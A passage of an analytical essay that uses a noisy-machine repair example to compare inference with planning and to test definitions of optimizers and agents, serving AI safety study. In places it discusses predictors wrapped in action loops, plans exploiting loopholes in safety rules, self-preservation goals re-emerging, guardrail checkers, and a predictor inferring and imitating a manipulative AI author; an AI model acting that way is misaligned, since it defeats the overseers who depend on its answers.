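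*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) makes the difference more precise by writing several kinds of inference as the maximisation of an expected score plus an entropy term, as in the ELBO. In ordinary inference, the entropy term includes uncertainty about both outcomes and actions. Planning uses the same score but leaves uncertainty about actions out of the entropy term. Given the overall chances of success for the two repairs, ordinary inference assigns B a probability of 61% and planning assigns it 100%. The paper concludes that planning is a distinct type of inference when outcomes are uncertain, and that the older substitutes work well only when there is little randomness.

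This only slightly qualifies the claim that planning and inference are the same computation. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues adapt a standard message-passing algorithm for inference to planning by changing the entropy terms. Someone who saw only that a system passes messages between variables, or improves a variational objective step by step, could not tell whether it was doing planning or inference.

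### Active inference

Active inference, a neuroscience theory developed by Karl Friston, goes furthest in treating action as inference. It starts from variational free energy, which is the negative of the ELBO. A system lowers its free energy by fitting its beliefs to its observations, which is how the theory describes perception. An organism can also lower its free energy by acting, since actions change what it observes.

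To choose between plans, the theory uses a second quantity, expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, split it into two terms:

G(π) = −E[log p̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))]

Here π is a plan, o a future observation, x the hidden state of the world and Q the system's beliefs. The distribution p̃ encodes the goals by giving high probability to preferred observations. The first term is low if the plan will probably lead to such observations. The divergence in the second term is the expected information gain, or how far the observation would move the system's beliefs. Lower values of G are better, so the formula favours plans that reach preferred outcomes or reduce uncertainty.

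Both terms matter in the repair problem, where the observation is whether the machine works afterwards. The table shows a weak preference, where p̃ gives success a probability of 0.6, and a strong preference, where p̃ gives it 0.9.

| p̃(success) | Repair | Preference term | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | A | 0.781 | 0.311 | 0.470 |
| 0.6 | B | 0.705 | 0.093 | 0.612 |
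| 0.9 | A | 1.570 | 0.311 | 1.259 |
| 0.9 | B | 1.158 | 0.093 | 1.065 |

With the weak preference, A wins because the result will show fairly clearly whether the belt was loose, even though A probably won't work. With the strong preference, B wins because its better chance of a working machine outweighs the information from A.

Millidge and colleagues report that Friston joins the two quantities by arguing that an organism must minimise free energy in everything it does, including selecting plans. So the only consistent belief it can have about its plans is that they will also minimise free energy in the future. Because the future is uncertain, it has to minimise the expected value.

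Millidge and colleagues object that this argument doesn't establish which quantity is the free energy of the future. They construct another candidate that, like the original, measures the misfit between beliefs and model and is an upper bound on expected surprise. When beliefs are exact, as in the repair example, this candidate equals the preference term. With the weak preference, minimizing it therefore selects B, while minimizing expected free energy selects A. Expected free energy is the new candidate minus the information gain, so the drive to explore comes from subtracting that term, not from the free energy principle. They don't object to rewarding information gain in practice, and they derive a similar reward from a different starting point, the divergence between predicted and desired futures.

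In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) recover expected free energy, plus a term that penalises changing beliefs, from variational free energy by adding what they call epistemic priors to the model. One of these priors favours observations that would be more informative about the model's parameters. In tests on two small mazes and a grid world with a locked door, the added priors were enough to produce information-seeking behaviour. The derivation doesn't contradict the earlier criticism, because the information-seeking comes from priors that Nuijten and colleagues chose for that purpose.

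The dispute shows that a "prior" can describe how often belts come loose, how much someone wants a working machine, or how much the system should value learning. An inference algorithm handles all three the same way, so an inspector would have to find out where each distribution came from to tell whether a system built entirely from inference has goals.

### Keeping beliefs separate from plans

Most practical systems handle the evidence and the goal separately. In the essay *Feedback is central to agency*, Alex Flint observes that agency generally seems to split into perception and planning, with perception passing beliefs to planning. A self-driving car first works out where the other vehicles are, then simulates many manoeuvres and picks one that reaches its destination safely. Flint contrasts this with a car that searches over explanations and plans together, where one candidate might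 be "there are two vehicles here, and we should turn left". Each candidate's score would combine how well the explanation fits the sensor data with how well the plan reaches the destination.

The joint search takes a lot of computation because it has to keep all past sensor data, repeat much of the same perceptual work for different plans, and consider every pairing of a possible state with a plan. If a machine has 30 parts, each either working or faulty, and there are a thousand possible repair plans, there are about a trillion pairs. A mechanic who first narrows the faults to ten likely combinations has to score only ten thousand.

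The repair example suggests another reason to separate them. The two best pairs in the first table, "loose belt, use A" and "cracked gear, use B", tie at 0.063, although B is much more likely to work. Any extra weight on success makes the search favour the loose belt. If the program computes its beliefs before the goal enters the calculation, the goal can't distort them. This prevents distortion across the whole system, as Levine's remedy does within the inference procedure.

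A predictor such as the Scientist AI can then be seen as the perception half of an agent without the planning half. The lack of planning is a real difference, and it removes the optimism error as long as nobody gives the predictor a desired outcome as evidence. But someone who wants an agent only has to add the planning half, which is the smaller of the two.

### Asking a predictor for a plan

The owner of the machine could get a plan from two ordinary forecasts by asking how likely the machine is to work if the mechanic uses A and if the mechanic uses B. A correct predictor gives 0.33 and 0.52, and a short program that picks the larger number completes the planner. Each forecast averages over the faults and conditions only on the noise and the proposed repair. Any search the predictor does is inference in the ordinary sense.

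"If the mechanic uses A" is different from "given that a mechanic used A". Suppose the mechanics in the records could see inside the machine, and used A on 90% of loose belts and 10% of the other faults. A succeeded 73% of the time and B 63%, because the mechanics used A mostly where it would work. A predictor that reports these figures describes the records correctly, but an owner who can't see the fault and relies on the figures will choose the worse repair.

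The owner must also define success carefully. If success means that a microphone stops picking up a grinding noise, then unplugging the microphone is the best plan available. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a larger version of this problem, taken from earlier work by Paul Christiano and colleagues. A program that always picked the action with the most happy people in its predicted camera images could choose a future in which people only look happy on camera, even if its forecast of the images were perfectly accurate. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that direct planning with such a model would probably require some access to what it represents about the world behind the cameras.

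They are more hopeful about asking for useful text. A user could condition a predictor on a researcher starting a project and then ask for the report the researcher writes a year later. The predictor has to infer what the researcher probably did in between, so its output contains work that nobody has done. As with the repairs, the user specifies an outcome and the inference fills in the steps that lead to it.

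Hubinger and colleagues describe two existing techniques that work in a similar way. Decision transformers learn, through ordinary supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, to predict the reward before producing the output that earns it, so a user can ask for a high reward and get a matching output. The other technique is reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. According to a theoretical result by Korbak and colleagues, this is equivalent to conditioning the original model, with the reward treated as a log probability, much as in Levine's tutorial. If the reward is 1 when an image shows a cat and 0 otherwise, maximising it is equivalent to conditioning on the image showing a cat.

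Strong conditions create a problem with the same structure as the optimism error. Hubinger and colleagues note that an exceptionally strong chess game was probably played by two brilliant humans if it dates from 1990, but almost certainly by a computer if it dates from 2022. They worry that asking a predictor for an extraordinary piece of research could similarly lead it to infer that the author is a manipulative AI. Suppose the predictor initially gives such an AI a probability of 0.001 of being the author. If the AI would produce a document this impressive with probability 0.1, and humans would do so with probability 0.00001, conditioning on the document raises the probability that the AI wrote it to 91%. The predictor would then generate the kind of text such an AI would write, even though the predictor has no goal of its own and has made no mistake in its inference.

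Asking for more than humans would normally produce is therefore riskier than making a modest request, because it conditions on something less likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that forecasts over a few days to a week might be safe enough to use for comparing possible actions, though they call this quite risky too. They also note that restraint by one careful group may not be enough, since trying a reckless query takes far fewer resources than training a model.

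### Putting a predictor in a loop

A program can carry out the predictor's answer, record the result and query the predictor again. Suppose it tries repair B first, and B fails. If the failed attempt doesn't change the fault, the predictor raises the probability of a loose belt from 0.29 to 0.49, because B rarely works on belts. The predicted chance of success is now 0.49 for A and 0.43 for a second attempt with B, so the program switches to A. Before the first attempt, the program's chance of fixing the machine within two attempts is 0.76.

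From outside, the system appears to pursue a goal, detect that its first approach has failed, and try another. But the predictor has only updated its probabilities and answered the same kind of question twice. It needs no memory, since the program can include the failed attempt in the next query. *Feedback is central to agency* describes the same structure in the self-driving car, where a search for a plan sits inside a larger cycle of action and observation.

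In their 2025 paper on the Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could build this kind of system, deliberately or by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having other software carry out the answers. Feeding new observations back into the queries could also make the system aware of its own situation. They think requesting plans could be dangerous even without a loop. Sampling highly probable plans might resemble reward maximisation, and if a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the plans could exploit loopholes in them. Goals such as self-preservation, which help with almost any other goal, could then return even though the system has no reward function.

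Their main technical safeguard is again a guardrail, in which another instance of the Scientist AI would check both queries and answers. They require the checker to be at least as capable as the system it checks, and they say that technical measures alone can't deal with these risks. A loop makes checking harder because a harmful plan may consist of steps that each look ordinary. The checker would have to estimate where the whole sequence leads, not only what the next answer does.

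### What separates a plan from a diagnosis

Suppose the machine is already working again. The mechanic chose between the two repairs by tossing a coin and forgot to write down which one it was, so the owner asks the predictor for the maintenance log. Success is now an observed fact, but the calculation uses the same table as before, and every number is the same as in the planning problem. The probability that the mechanic used B is 61%. If the mechanic later remembers using A, the probability that the belt was loose becomes 0.79, and this time that is the right belief to act on, for instance when ordering spare parts.

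| Task | What the program conditions on | What is unknown | What happens to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The recorded noise | The fault | The owner learns the probable fault |
| Reconstruction | The noise and an observed success | The fault and a past repair | The owner learns the probable repair |
| Planning by conditioning | The noise and a desired success | The fault and a future repair | The mechanic carries out the repair |
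| Planning by forecasts | The noise and each possible repair in turn | The fault and whether the repair succeeds | A program carries out the repair with the best forecast |

Whether the calculation is a plan depends on whether anyone can still take the actions among its unknowns. Having actions there isn't enough, since the reconstruction has them too. Conditioning on a success that has already happened is harmless, but conditioning on one that hasn't is a way of setting a goal. Planning by forecasts requires neither change inside the predictor. The program that uses the forecasts contains both the goal and the choice, so examining the predictor's search would not reveal them.

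## Whether inference search meets the definitions of an optimizer and an agent

Researchers have proposed several definitions meant to distinguish optimizers and agents from other systems, and the noisy machine is a simple test case for them. A program starts from the recorded noise, runs one of the inference loops over the three faults, outputs a probability of 0.375 for the cracked gear, and stops.

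### Definitions of an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through "possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies, or similar" for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The definition depends on the system's algorithm, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, so the only optimizer involved is the person who searched for a good design.

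The variational loop fits this definition exactly. Its candidates are distributions over the faults, any of which could be its output, and its code computes and increases the ELBO. The Metropolis walk is harder to classify because its candidates are faults, which aren't on the definition's list, so whether they count depends on how broadly we read "or similar". A broad reading seems right, because Hubinger and colleagues also count learning algorithms, which search through the parameters of a network. But the walk also doesn't search for the best fault. It spends 37.5% of its time at the cracked gear, compared with 33% if it chose faults uniformly at random. A third program could add up the three products and give the same probabilities without searching, so it would not be an optimizer.

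A definition based on structure will classify some programs with identical outputs differently, so we can learn little about danger from the label alone. Hubinger and colleagues worry about optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system with internal search will have a coherent objective, but admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. The ELBO is a coherent objective, but nothing that happens to the machine after it gives its answer can raise the ELBO. Bengio and colleagues describe reasoning as an optimization problem, whether the aim is to find a strategy or an explanation, so their case for the Scientist AI doesn't depend on avoiding the word "optimization".

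Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, objects that the 2019 definition covers only selection, while people also use "optimization" to mean control. A selection process can try any candidate, gets direct feedback on each, and is judged only on its final result. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path through the world, and each move affects which moves are possible later. The 2019 definition excludes thermostats, plants and missiles that steer by formula, however well they reach a target, because they control without searching. A chess program is a controller that uses selection to choose each move. The diagnosing loop is a selection process, because trying the belt first doesn't change the gear's score of 0.09, and the loop controls only which candidate it scores next.

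In a later essay, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski considers another criterion, which requires a system to represent its objective separately from its model of the world and combine the two to plan. The loop doesn't meet this criterion because its score is the prior times the likelihood, and these are its model of the machine. The repair planner does meet it, because its programmer added a success variable to the model.

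It also matters whether a search tries its candidates in the world or in a model. A mechanic who swaps one part after another until the noise stops is searching the machine itself. A program could do the same with a model of the machine, changing only numbers in its memory. Inference loops and route planners both search models, so this distinction can't separate inference from planning. It does show why models are so useful, since an engineer can build one before knowing what people will ask, then use it for diagnosis, repairs and much else.

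Flint's definition of an optimising system doesn't depend on the algorithm. As *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports it, anything that reliably ends up in one of a few target states counts. The computer's memory meets this definition on the three-fault problem, because the variational loop ends at the same distribution from any reasonable starting guess, and changing the guess halfway through would only delay it. The machine with the loose belt doesn't meet it, because the loop leaves the belt as loose as it was. Kenton and colleagues object that the definition doesn't specify which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment.

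In the comments on *Selection vs Control*, one reader argued that internal search is always a special case of Flint's optimization. Another replied that a search inside an inaccurate model may optimize nothing in the outside world, and the first answered that the program's own variables would still converge. Both claims are true of the diagnosing loop, whose variables converge without affecting the machine.

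### Definitions of an agent

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, apply Bayes' rule to the question of whether something is an agent. One can describe a system as a device, by listing which outputs follow which inputs, or as an agent, by naming a goal and working out which outputs would serve it. With equal prior odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

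where M_agent and M_device are the probabilities that all agent descriptions and all device descriptions, each suitably weighted, give to the observed outputs. A falling stone comes out as a device, since a wish to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are short. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play well without any tree search, is much easier to describe by the goal of winning than by its weights. So a system needs no search to be an agent in this sense.

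Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. An agent description only named one of the four balloons as the goal. A device description gave a reaction for each of 24 situations, which allows about 10^14 different devices. Some of the triangle's paths fitted an agent description better, and others fitted a device description better.

The diagnosing loop is a borderline case like the thermostat. It can be described as a device ("apply Bayes' rule to the noise") or as an agent ("give the most accurate probability"), and both descriptions predict an output of 0.375. Suppose a description's weight halves with every extra bit of length. The probability that the loop is an agent is then about 0.001 if the device description is 10 bits shorter, and about 0.999 if the agent description is 10 bits shorter. These lengths depend on the language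 of description, so the answer depends partly on the observer, as Orseau and colleagues accept.

The method is better at detecting a goal that would distort the answers. Suppose the program names one fault per query, sampled from the posterior. The owner suspects that it favours a belt manufacturer, naming the belt half the time and each of the other two faults a quarter of the time. If the program answers 100 queries about the same noise and names the faults in roughly the posterior proportions, the odds against the owner's suspicion are about 8,700 to 1.

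Kenton and colleagues criticise this approach for considering only what a system actually does. A rock may be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would choose differently if its choices had different effects. For example, a firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition under the name "functional agency".

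Suppose the owner replaces whichever part gets the highest probability. A new owner then takes over and scraps the machine whenever the probability of a cracked gear is above 0.35. The loop still outputs 0.375, because neither the prior nor the likelihood depends on what owners do with the answer.

The output does respond to other changes. If cracked gears become twice as common and loose belts correspondingly rarer, and the programmer updates the priors to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the output for the gear rises to 0.56. Kenton and colleagues distinguish this kind of response from a decision by cutting a variable off from everything it affects and checking whether it still responds. A mouse that can no longer influence where it ends up has no reason to adjust its choices to the position of the cheese. The loop would output 0.56 even if nobody read the answer, so by this test its output is not a decision.

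For Kenton and colleagues, whether a system is an agent can depend on whether we count the process that made it. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of reinforcement learning, where the training process is an agent but the finished policy, in general, is not. They also discuss the critic in an actor-critic system, which closely resembles a predictor. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and its score is minus the squared error of the prediction. They classify it as a decision-maker whose utility is accuracy. By the same reasoning, a trained predictor together with its training process is an agent whose goal is a good score for its predictions.

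The actor follows the critic's advice, and together they steer the world towards reward. An analyst who treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the background would miss this, because the system would then appear to have no incentive to influence the world. A predictor and a program that acts on its forecasts are related in the same way, so it would be a mistake to be reassured because the predictor alone appears to have no such incentive.

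MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function U than by assuming that it chooses at random:

MEG_U(π) = max E[log π_U(d | s) − log(1/n)]

Here π is the system's actual policy, d is its choice among n options, and s is what it has observed. The maximum runs over model policies π_U that reach some level of expected utility and are otherwise as random as possible. A mouse that can go left or right has a MEG of 0.19 if it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) if it always does.

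Suppose again that the program names one fault, sampled from the posterior, and let U be 1 if it names the right fault and 0 otherwise. For the grinding noise, the program's MEG is only 0.005, because the three probabilities are so close that sampling from them is almost the same as picking a fault with equal chances. If a clearer noise made the probabilities 0.98 for the gear and 0.01 for each of the others, the MEG would be 0.99. A program that always named the most probable fault would have an MEG of 1.10 in both cases. If the program instead reported the gear's probability to three decimal places, and U were a score that only the correct figure maximises, its MEG would be 6.9, the highest possible value for 1,001 available answers. By this measure, a perfect predictor is as goal-directed as a system can be, with accuracy as the goal.

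MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for outcomes that a system can't affect. If the owner locks every answer in a drawer, the predictor therefore has no goal-directedness towards a working machine. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that in a maze without cheese, every way of moving fits the goal of getting cheese equally well. Similarly, the predictor's MEG is zero because the drawer is locked, and a program that would mislead its owner if it had the chance would also have a MEG of zero. The test in *Discovering Agents* is more informative here, because its result depends on what the program would do if its answers had different effects.

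Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires all of affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness, and intelligence. The Scientist AI is supposed to be very intelligent, but it has few affordances, because every query has one correct probability and the system has no other output to choose. Approximation loosens this restriction slightly, since the output can differ from the correct probability. In the earlier example, ten rounds of sampling gave 0.395 when the exact answer was 0.38, though nothing in the procedure selects the direction of the error.

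Their test for goal-directedness is whether a system breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A classifier trained in the usual way on the likelihood of the data counts as having no goal, while one that puts double weight on one class has a preference. Doubling the weight on cracked gears changes the three products to 0.07, 0.08 and 0.18, which raises the gear's probability from 0.375 to 0.55. But 0.55 would also be the right answer if the repair records contained twice as many cracked gears and the same number of belts and bearings, so an inspector has to find out what the evidence supports before applying the test.

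The most recent definition comes from active inference researchers. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require that a system's actions follow from its beliefs and desires, that those actions are rational given its model of the world, and that an observer can explain them by tracing them to internal states. The diagnosing loop has beliefs and is easy to explain, but it has no desires, which active inference represents as preferences about what a system will observe next.

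Wilson and colleagues measure agency by empowerment, the maximum information, in bits, that a system's actions can carry about its next observation. In their example, an agent in a maze starts with 1 bit, drops to 0 bits in a trap where every action leads to the same observation, and has 1.58 bits after visiting a cue that makes all three actions distinguishable. A loop that answers one query and stops has 0 bits. But if the owner always replaced the part that the program named, and the next noise revealed which part that was, the program could have up to 1.58 bits without any change to its code. Wilson and colleagues distinguish this objective control from the control that an agent's model attributes to it. The second kind would still be zero for a program whose model leaves out its own answers.

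The table compares the loop with a larger system in which a short program gets a forecast for each repair and carries out the repair with the better forecast.

| Definition | The diagnosing loop | The loop and a program that chooses repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer (Hubinger and colleagues) | Yes if variational; for sampling, only on a broad reading | Yes, it also searches over repairs |
| Selection or control (*Selection vs Control*) | Selection | Control that uses selection |
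| Optimising system (Flint) | Only the computer's memory | The machine as well |
| Agent or device (Orseau and colleagues) | Depends on the language of description | Probably an agent |
| Adapts to consequences (Kenton and colleagues) | No, unless training counts | Yes, if news about the repairs reaches the forecasts |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | High for accuracy, zero for outcomes it can't affect | 0.69 for a working machine, the maximum with two repairs |
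| Three pillars (Bengio and colleagues) | Intelligence, few affordances, no goal | All three |
| Active inference (Wilson and colleagues) | Beliefs only, 0 bits | Beliefs and a preference, 0.03 bits |

The definitions give different answers for the loop mainly because some of them count accuracy as a goal. Under none of them does the loop have a goal that concerns the machine. Once the second program is added, nearly all of them give the answer we would expect for a planner. Empowerment is the exception because it measures control over outcomes, and a system can have little control even when it is clearly trying to do something. Its value here is close to zero because the chances of success are 0.33 and 0.52, so knowing which repair was chosen barely helps predict what happens next.

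### Direct and amortised optimizers

The way a system computes its answers might affect how safe it is, even if people don't agree on these definitions. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, divides systems into direct optimizers, which work out the best response afresh in each situation, and amortised optimizers, which apply a mapping learned in training. Tree search in chess is direct and needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while an amortised chess player has to be trained on millions of games.

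The essay argues that the risks differ for the same reason. Only computing power limits a direct optimizer, so with enough of it, the optimizer can behave in ways unrelated to its past behaviour. An amortised system generalises from its training data and will mostly stay close to that data. More computation helps it better approximate the posterior over solutions of the kind in its data. If that posterior gives little probability to dangerous outputs, more computation should make the system safer, and the main remaining risk is that it generalises wrongly.

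The essay's mathematical example of direct optimization is variational inference for a single data point, so the diagnosing loop, which searches at query time, belongs in the same class as a chess engine. The essay's argument about risk carries over only in part. With unlimited computation, the chess engine finds the winning move, however strange, while the diagnosing loop finds 0.29, 0.33 and 0.375, the same three numbers a perfect amortised network would give. The danger in the chess case comes from maximising a reward, which often goes together with computing an answer afresh but doesn't have to. The part of the argument that does apply to inference is that a loop can settle on a combination of faults that appears nowhere in the records, where a network would probably return something more familiar.

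Another objection to the distinction is that "direct optimizer" is close to a new name for the 2019 definition of an optimizer, since both describe a system that chooses its output by optimizing an objective as it runs. The new term therefore doesn't settle the doubtful cases. One commenter on the essay also questions whether direct optimization needs visible repetition, given how many different computations a network can perform in a single pass. For example, Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations by combining rows, can find the exact minimum of a quadratic function without comparing candidates. The lack of a loop is therefore weak evidence that a system doesn't optimize.

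Another commenter objects to the reassuring half of the argument because "everything can be phrased as distribution modelling". A network trained on examples of highly effective plans would model a distribution over highly effective plans. According to a further comment, developers with more computing power may use it to generate training data. If a search produces that data, an amortised system will learn whatever the search found, including solutions nobody wanted. These replies seem right insofar as an amortised system is only as safe as its training data.

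Demski goes further in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, arguing that two systems with equally bad consequences deserve equal concern, whatever algorithms they run. Demski sees no sharp line between search and memory. Brute-force search shades into heuristic search, then into efficient iterative methods such as Newton's, then into calculus, decision trees and finally lookup tables. Demski makes an exception, important for predictors, for question-answering systems that are completely myopic, meaning they give no weight to anything beyond the present answer, because such systems don't steer the world in any direction, even if their answers are bad. However, the exception depends on how "completely myopic" is defined, and Demski is unsure how to define it.

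### Giving the loop a new objective

On another view, search is dangerous when it is general-purpose, meaning that it accepts any objective from a broad class and returns something that scores well. Proponents of this view regard scoring candidates one after another as the crudest method of search, and one that people rarely use. People split a hard problem into smaller ones, look for analogies, and may consider only a few dozen complete solutions. Critics reply that such a broad definition covers every way of solving problems, even a lookup table. Proponents answer that a lookup table works for only a handful of problems, while general-purpose search works for a great many.

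The practical question for a predictor is whether someone could add a score for outcomes to its inference loop without rebuilding it. This is easy to try with the Metropolis walk, because its acceptance rule works with any positive score. Suppose a new belt costs $20, a bearing $80 and a gear $300. With one line of code, the programmer can multiply each fault's score by exp(−cost/100), and the walk then spends 59% of its time at the loose belt and 5% at the cracked gear.

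The result is an optimistic diagnosis, not a plan, because nobody can choose which fault the machine already has. If each candidate pairs a fault with a repair, the same change produces a policy, as it did when the program conditioned on success. A new score turns inference into planning only when the candidates include actions and the model can forecast their results. A predictor built for one narrow kind of diagnosis may meet neither condition, but a general-purpose predictor will meet both, because people will want to ask it what would happen if they did something.

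Variational inference is as easy to redirect, since a programmer can replace the log of prior times likelihood in the ELBO with another function. Trained samplers are less flexible. A GFlowNet learns to match one score, so a developer with a new score has to retrain it or reweight its samples by the ratio of the new score to the old. Reweighting fails if the sampler rarely produces good samples. For example, if one sample in a million is a workable plan, ten samples will almost certainly contain none.

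The Predictor in the Scientist AI design has no input for a score, so a user cannot redirect it in the simplest way, by supplying a new score. But a user can still ask for a plan by conditioning on a desired outcome, which can have much the same effect. How easily someone can redirect the system therefore depends on which queries it answers as well as on its code.

In all of these cases, a person supplies the new objective, and nothing in the loop searches for one. Inside a trained network, another part of the same network could conceivably supply the objective. Whether training produces such networks is a separate, empirical question.

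### Structure, behaviour and consequences

Much of the disagreement arises because the definitions test for different properties. The 2019 definition concerns internal structure, so applying it requires looking inside the system. Orseau and colleagues start from observed behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues largely do the same, but also require that the behaviour can affect the goal. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the system would behave differently if its outputs had different effects. That question comes closest to the safety concern, because a predictor becomes dangerous when the effects of an answer influence which answer it gives. Neither the presence of search nor a high score for accuracy shows whether a predictor is influenced in this way.

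Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of these approaches can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a behavioural measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They see a similar problem with classifiers trained to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Both methods have trouble telling a goal from a slightly more specific one. For example, someone who wants to win a tennis match and someone who wants to win it by a certain margin may play the same way for most of it.

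Predictors have a version of this problem too, since one system might aim at true answers and another at answers that the records will later confirm. As long as the answers can't affect the records, the two systems behave identically and get identical scores. But suppose the owner replaces whichever part the predictor names and logs that part as the fault. The log will then confirm a confident wrong answer, so giving one serves the second system's aim. To tell the two systems apart, an evaluator needs to test them on queries where the answer affects the records.

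## What hard search over hypotheses can turn up

A search that only estimates a posterior can still return something harmful. The score may be wrong for some hypotheses, and a harder search is more likely to find them. A hypothesis may also score well because it contains a planner that predicts the evidence accurately, and that planner's choices could shape the system's answers.

### How hard a search selects

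Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favours high-scoring candidates over what an unselected draw would give. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions measures it in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For the noisy machine, an unselected draw comes from the prior, so exact posterior sampling applies a pressure of

KL(posterior ‖ prior) = 0.29 log(0.29/0.7) + 0.33 log(0.33/0.2) + 0.375 log(0.375/0.1) = 0.41 nats

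As the Metropolis walk runs longer, its samples get closer to the posterior and the divergence settles at 0.41. The prior, the likelihoods and the evidence determine that value, so extending the walk further doesn't change it.

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, does not settle at such a point. Many papers gave its divergence from the unselected distribution as log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, and that the true divergence can level off as n grows when one outcome is common. The table gives both figures for the three faults, with candidates drawn from the prior and scored by likelihood.

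| Method | Probability of reporting the gear | Divergence from the prior | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior sampling | 0.375 | 0.41 | |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Best of 16 | 0.81 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| Best of 64 | 0.999 | 2.29 | 3.17 |

With 16 draws, the program reports a cracked gear 81% of the time on evidence that supports it only 37.5% of the time. The divergence can't exceed 2.30 in this case, because once the program always reports the gear, more selection can't change its reports. But each long explanation is so improbable that the formula is nearly exact for any realistic n, and the divergence keeps growing with n. The bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) imply that best-of-n can make an outcome at most n times as likely as before, but only computing power limits n.

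Evidence can justify a large divergence. A noise that proved the gear was cracked would also move the posterior 2.30 nats from the prior. Pressure beyond what the evidence supports is a problem because it also selects for mistakes in the score. Suppose a neural network scores a huge set of equally good hypotheses, and scores one in a million of them a thousand times too high. A faithful sampler returns one of these overrated hypotheses about 0.1% of the time. A program that keeps the highest-scoring of a million draws returns one 63% of the time, and with five million draws it does so 99% of the time. Sampling doesn't protect against larger errors, though. If the network scored the same hypotheses a million times too high, the sampler would return one of them half the time.

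Some of these errors would be systematic in the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues explain that the likelihood of a theory may come from approximate inference, which tends to underrate theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. They think this is partly useful because it would lead the system to use chemistry for large molecules instead of quantum equations it can't solve. They also warn that optimizing a plan against an overconfident world model can produce "false treasures" that exist only in the model.

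According to the same 2025 paper, changing the temperature of a GFlowNet, the type of trained sampler it proposes, can turn the sampler into an approximate combinatorial optimizer. At a temperature of 1, the sampler returns the cracked gear with probability 0.375. At 0.1, which has the effect of raising each hypothesis's score to the tenth power, the probability is 0.72, and it approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. The temperature therefore determines whether the system approximates the posterior or maximises the score. The paper mentions this when discussing run-time searches for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of an answer. At a low temperature, such a search could favour explanations that make the answer look certain, whether or not they are right.

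### When the most probable answer is a poor one

The cracked gear is the most probable fault, but it is the wrong diagnosis in 62.5% of cases. With more unknowns, the most probable hypothesis can be even more misleading. Suppose each of 30 parts is independently faulty with probability 0.1. The most probable list of faults is the empty one, so a program that searched perfectly for the most probable list would report that nothing was wrong. But the empty list has a probability of only 4%, and machines have three faulty parts on average. Any particular list of three faults is far less probable than the empty list, but there are 4,060 such lists, and together they have a probability of 24%.

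This problem arose in machine translation. Translation programs of the late 2010s assigned a probability to every possible translation and looked for the most probable one with beam search, which keeps only a few of the best partial translations at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne replaced beam search with an exact search in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019). Adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so their program could safely abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one it had found.

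Stahlberg and Byrne used exact search to find the German translation to which a model assigned the highest probability. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, that translation was empty. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and these failures kept its output usable. With a larger model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter of the source length, many of the most probable ones were only slightly longer than that. Dividing the log probability by the translation's length corrected the lengths, but exact search still scored slightly below ordinary beam search.

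The training data contained no empty translations. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) traces part of the problem to label smoothing, a training technique that lowers the probability of the correct word at each position by about five percentage points. If this reduces each word's probability from 0.90 to 0.85, a correct translation of 40 words becomes about ten times less probable. An empty translation is just an end marker, so the reduction barely affects it, and the small errors in each word's score add up to a large error when whole translations are compared.

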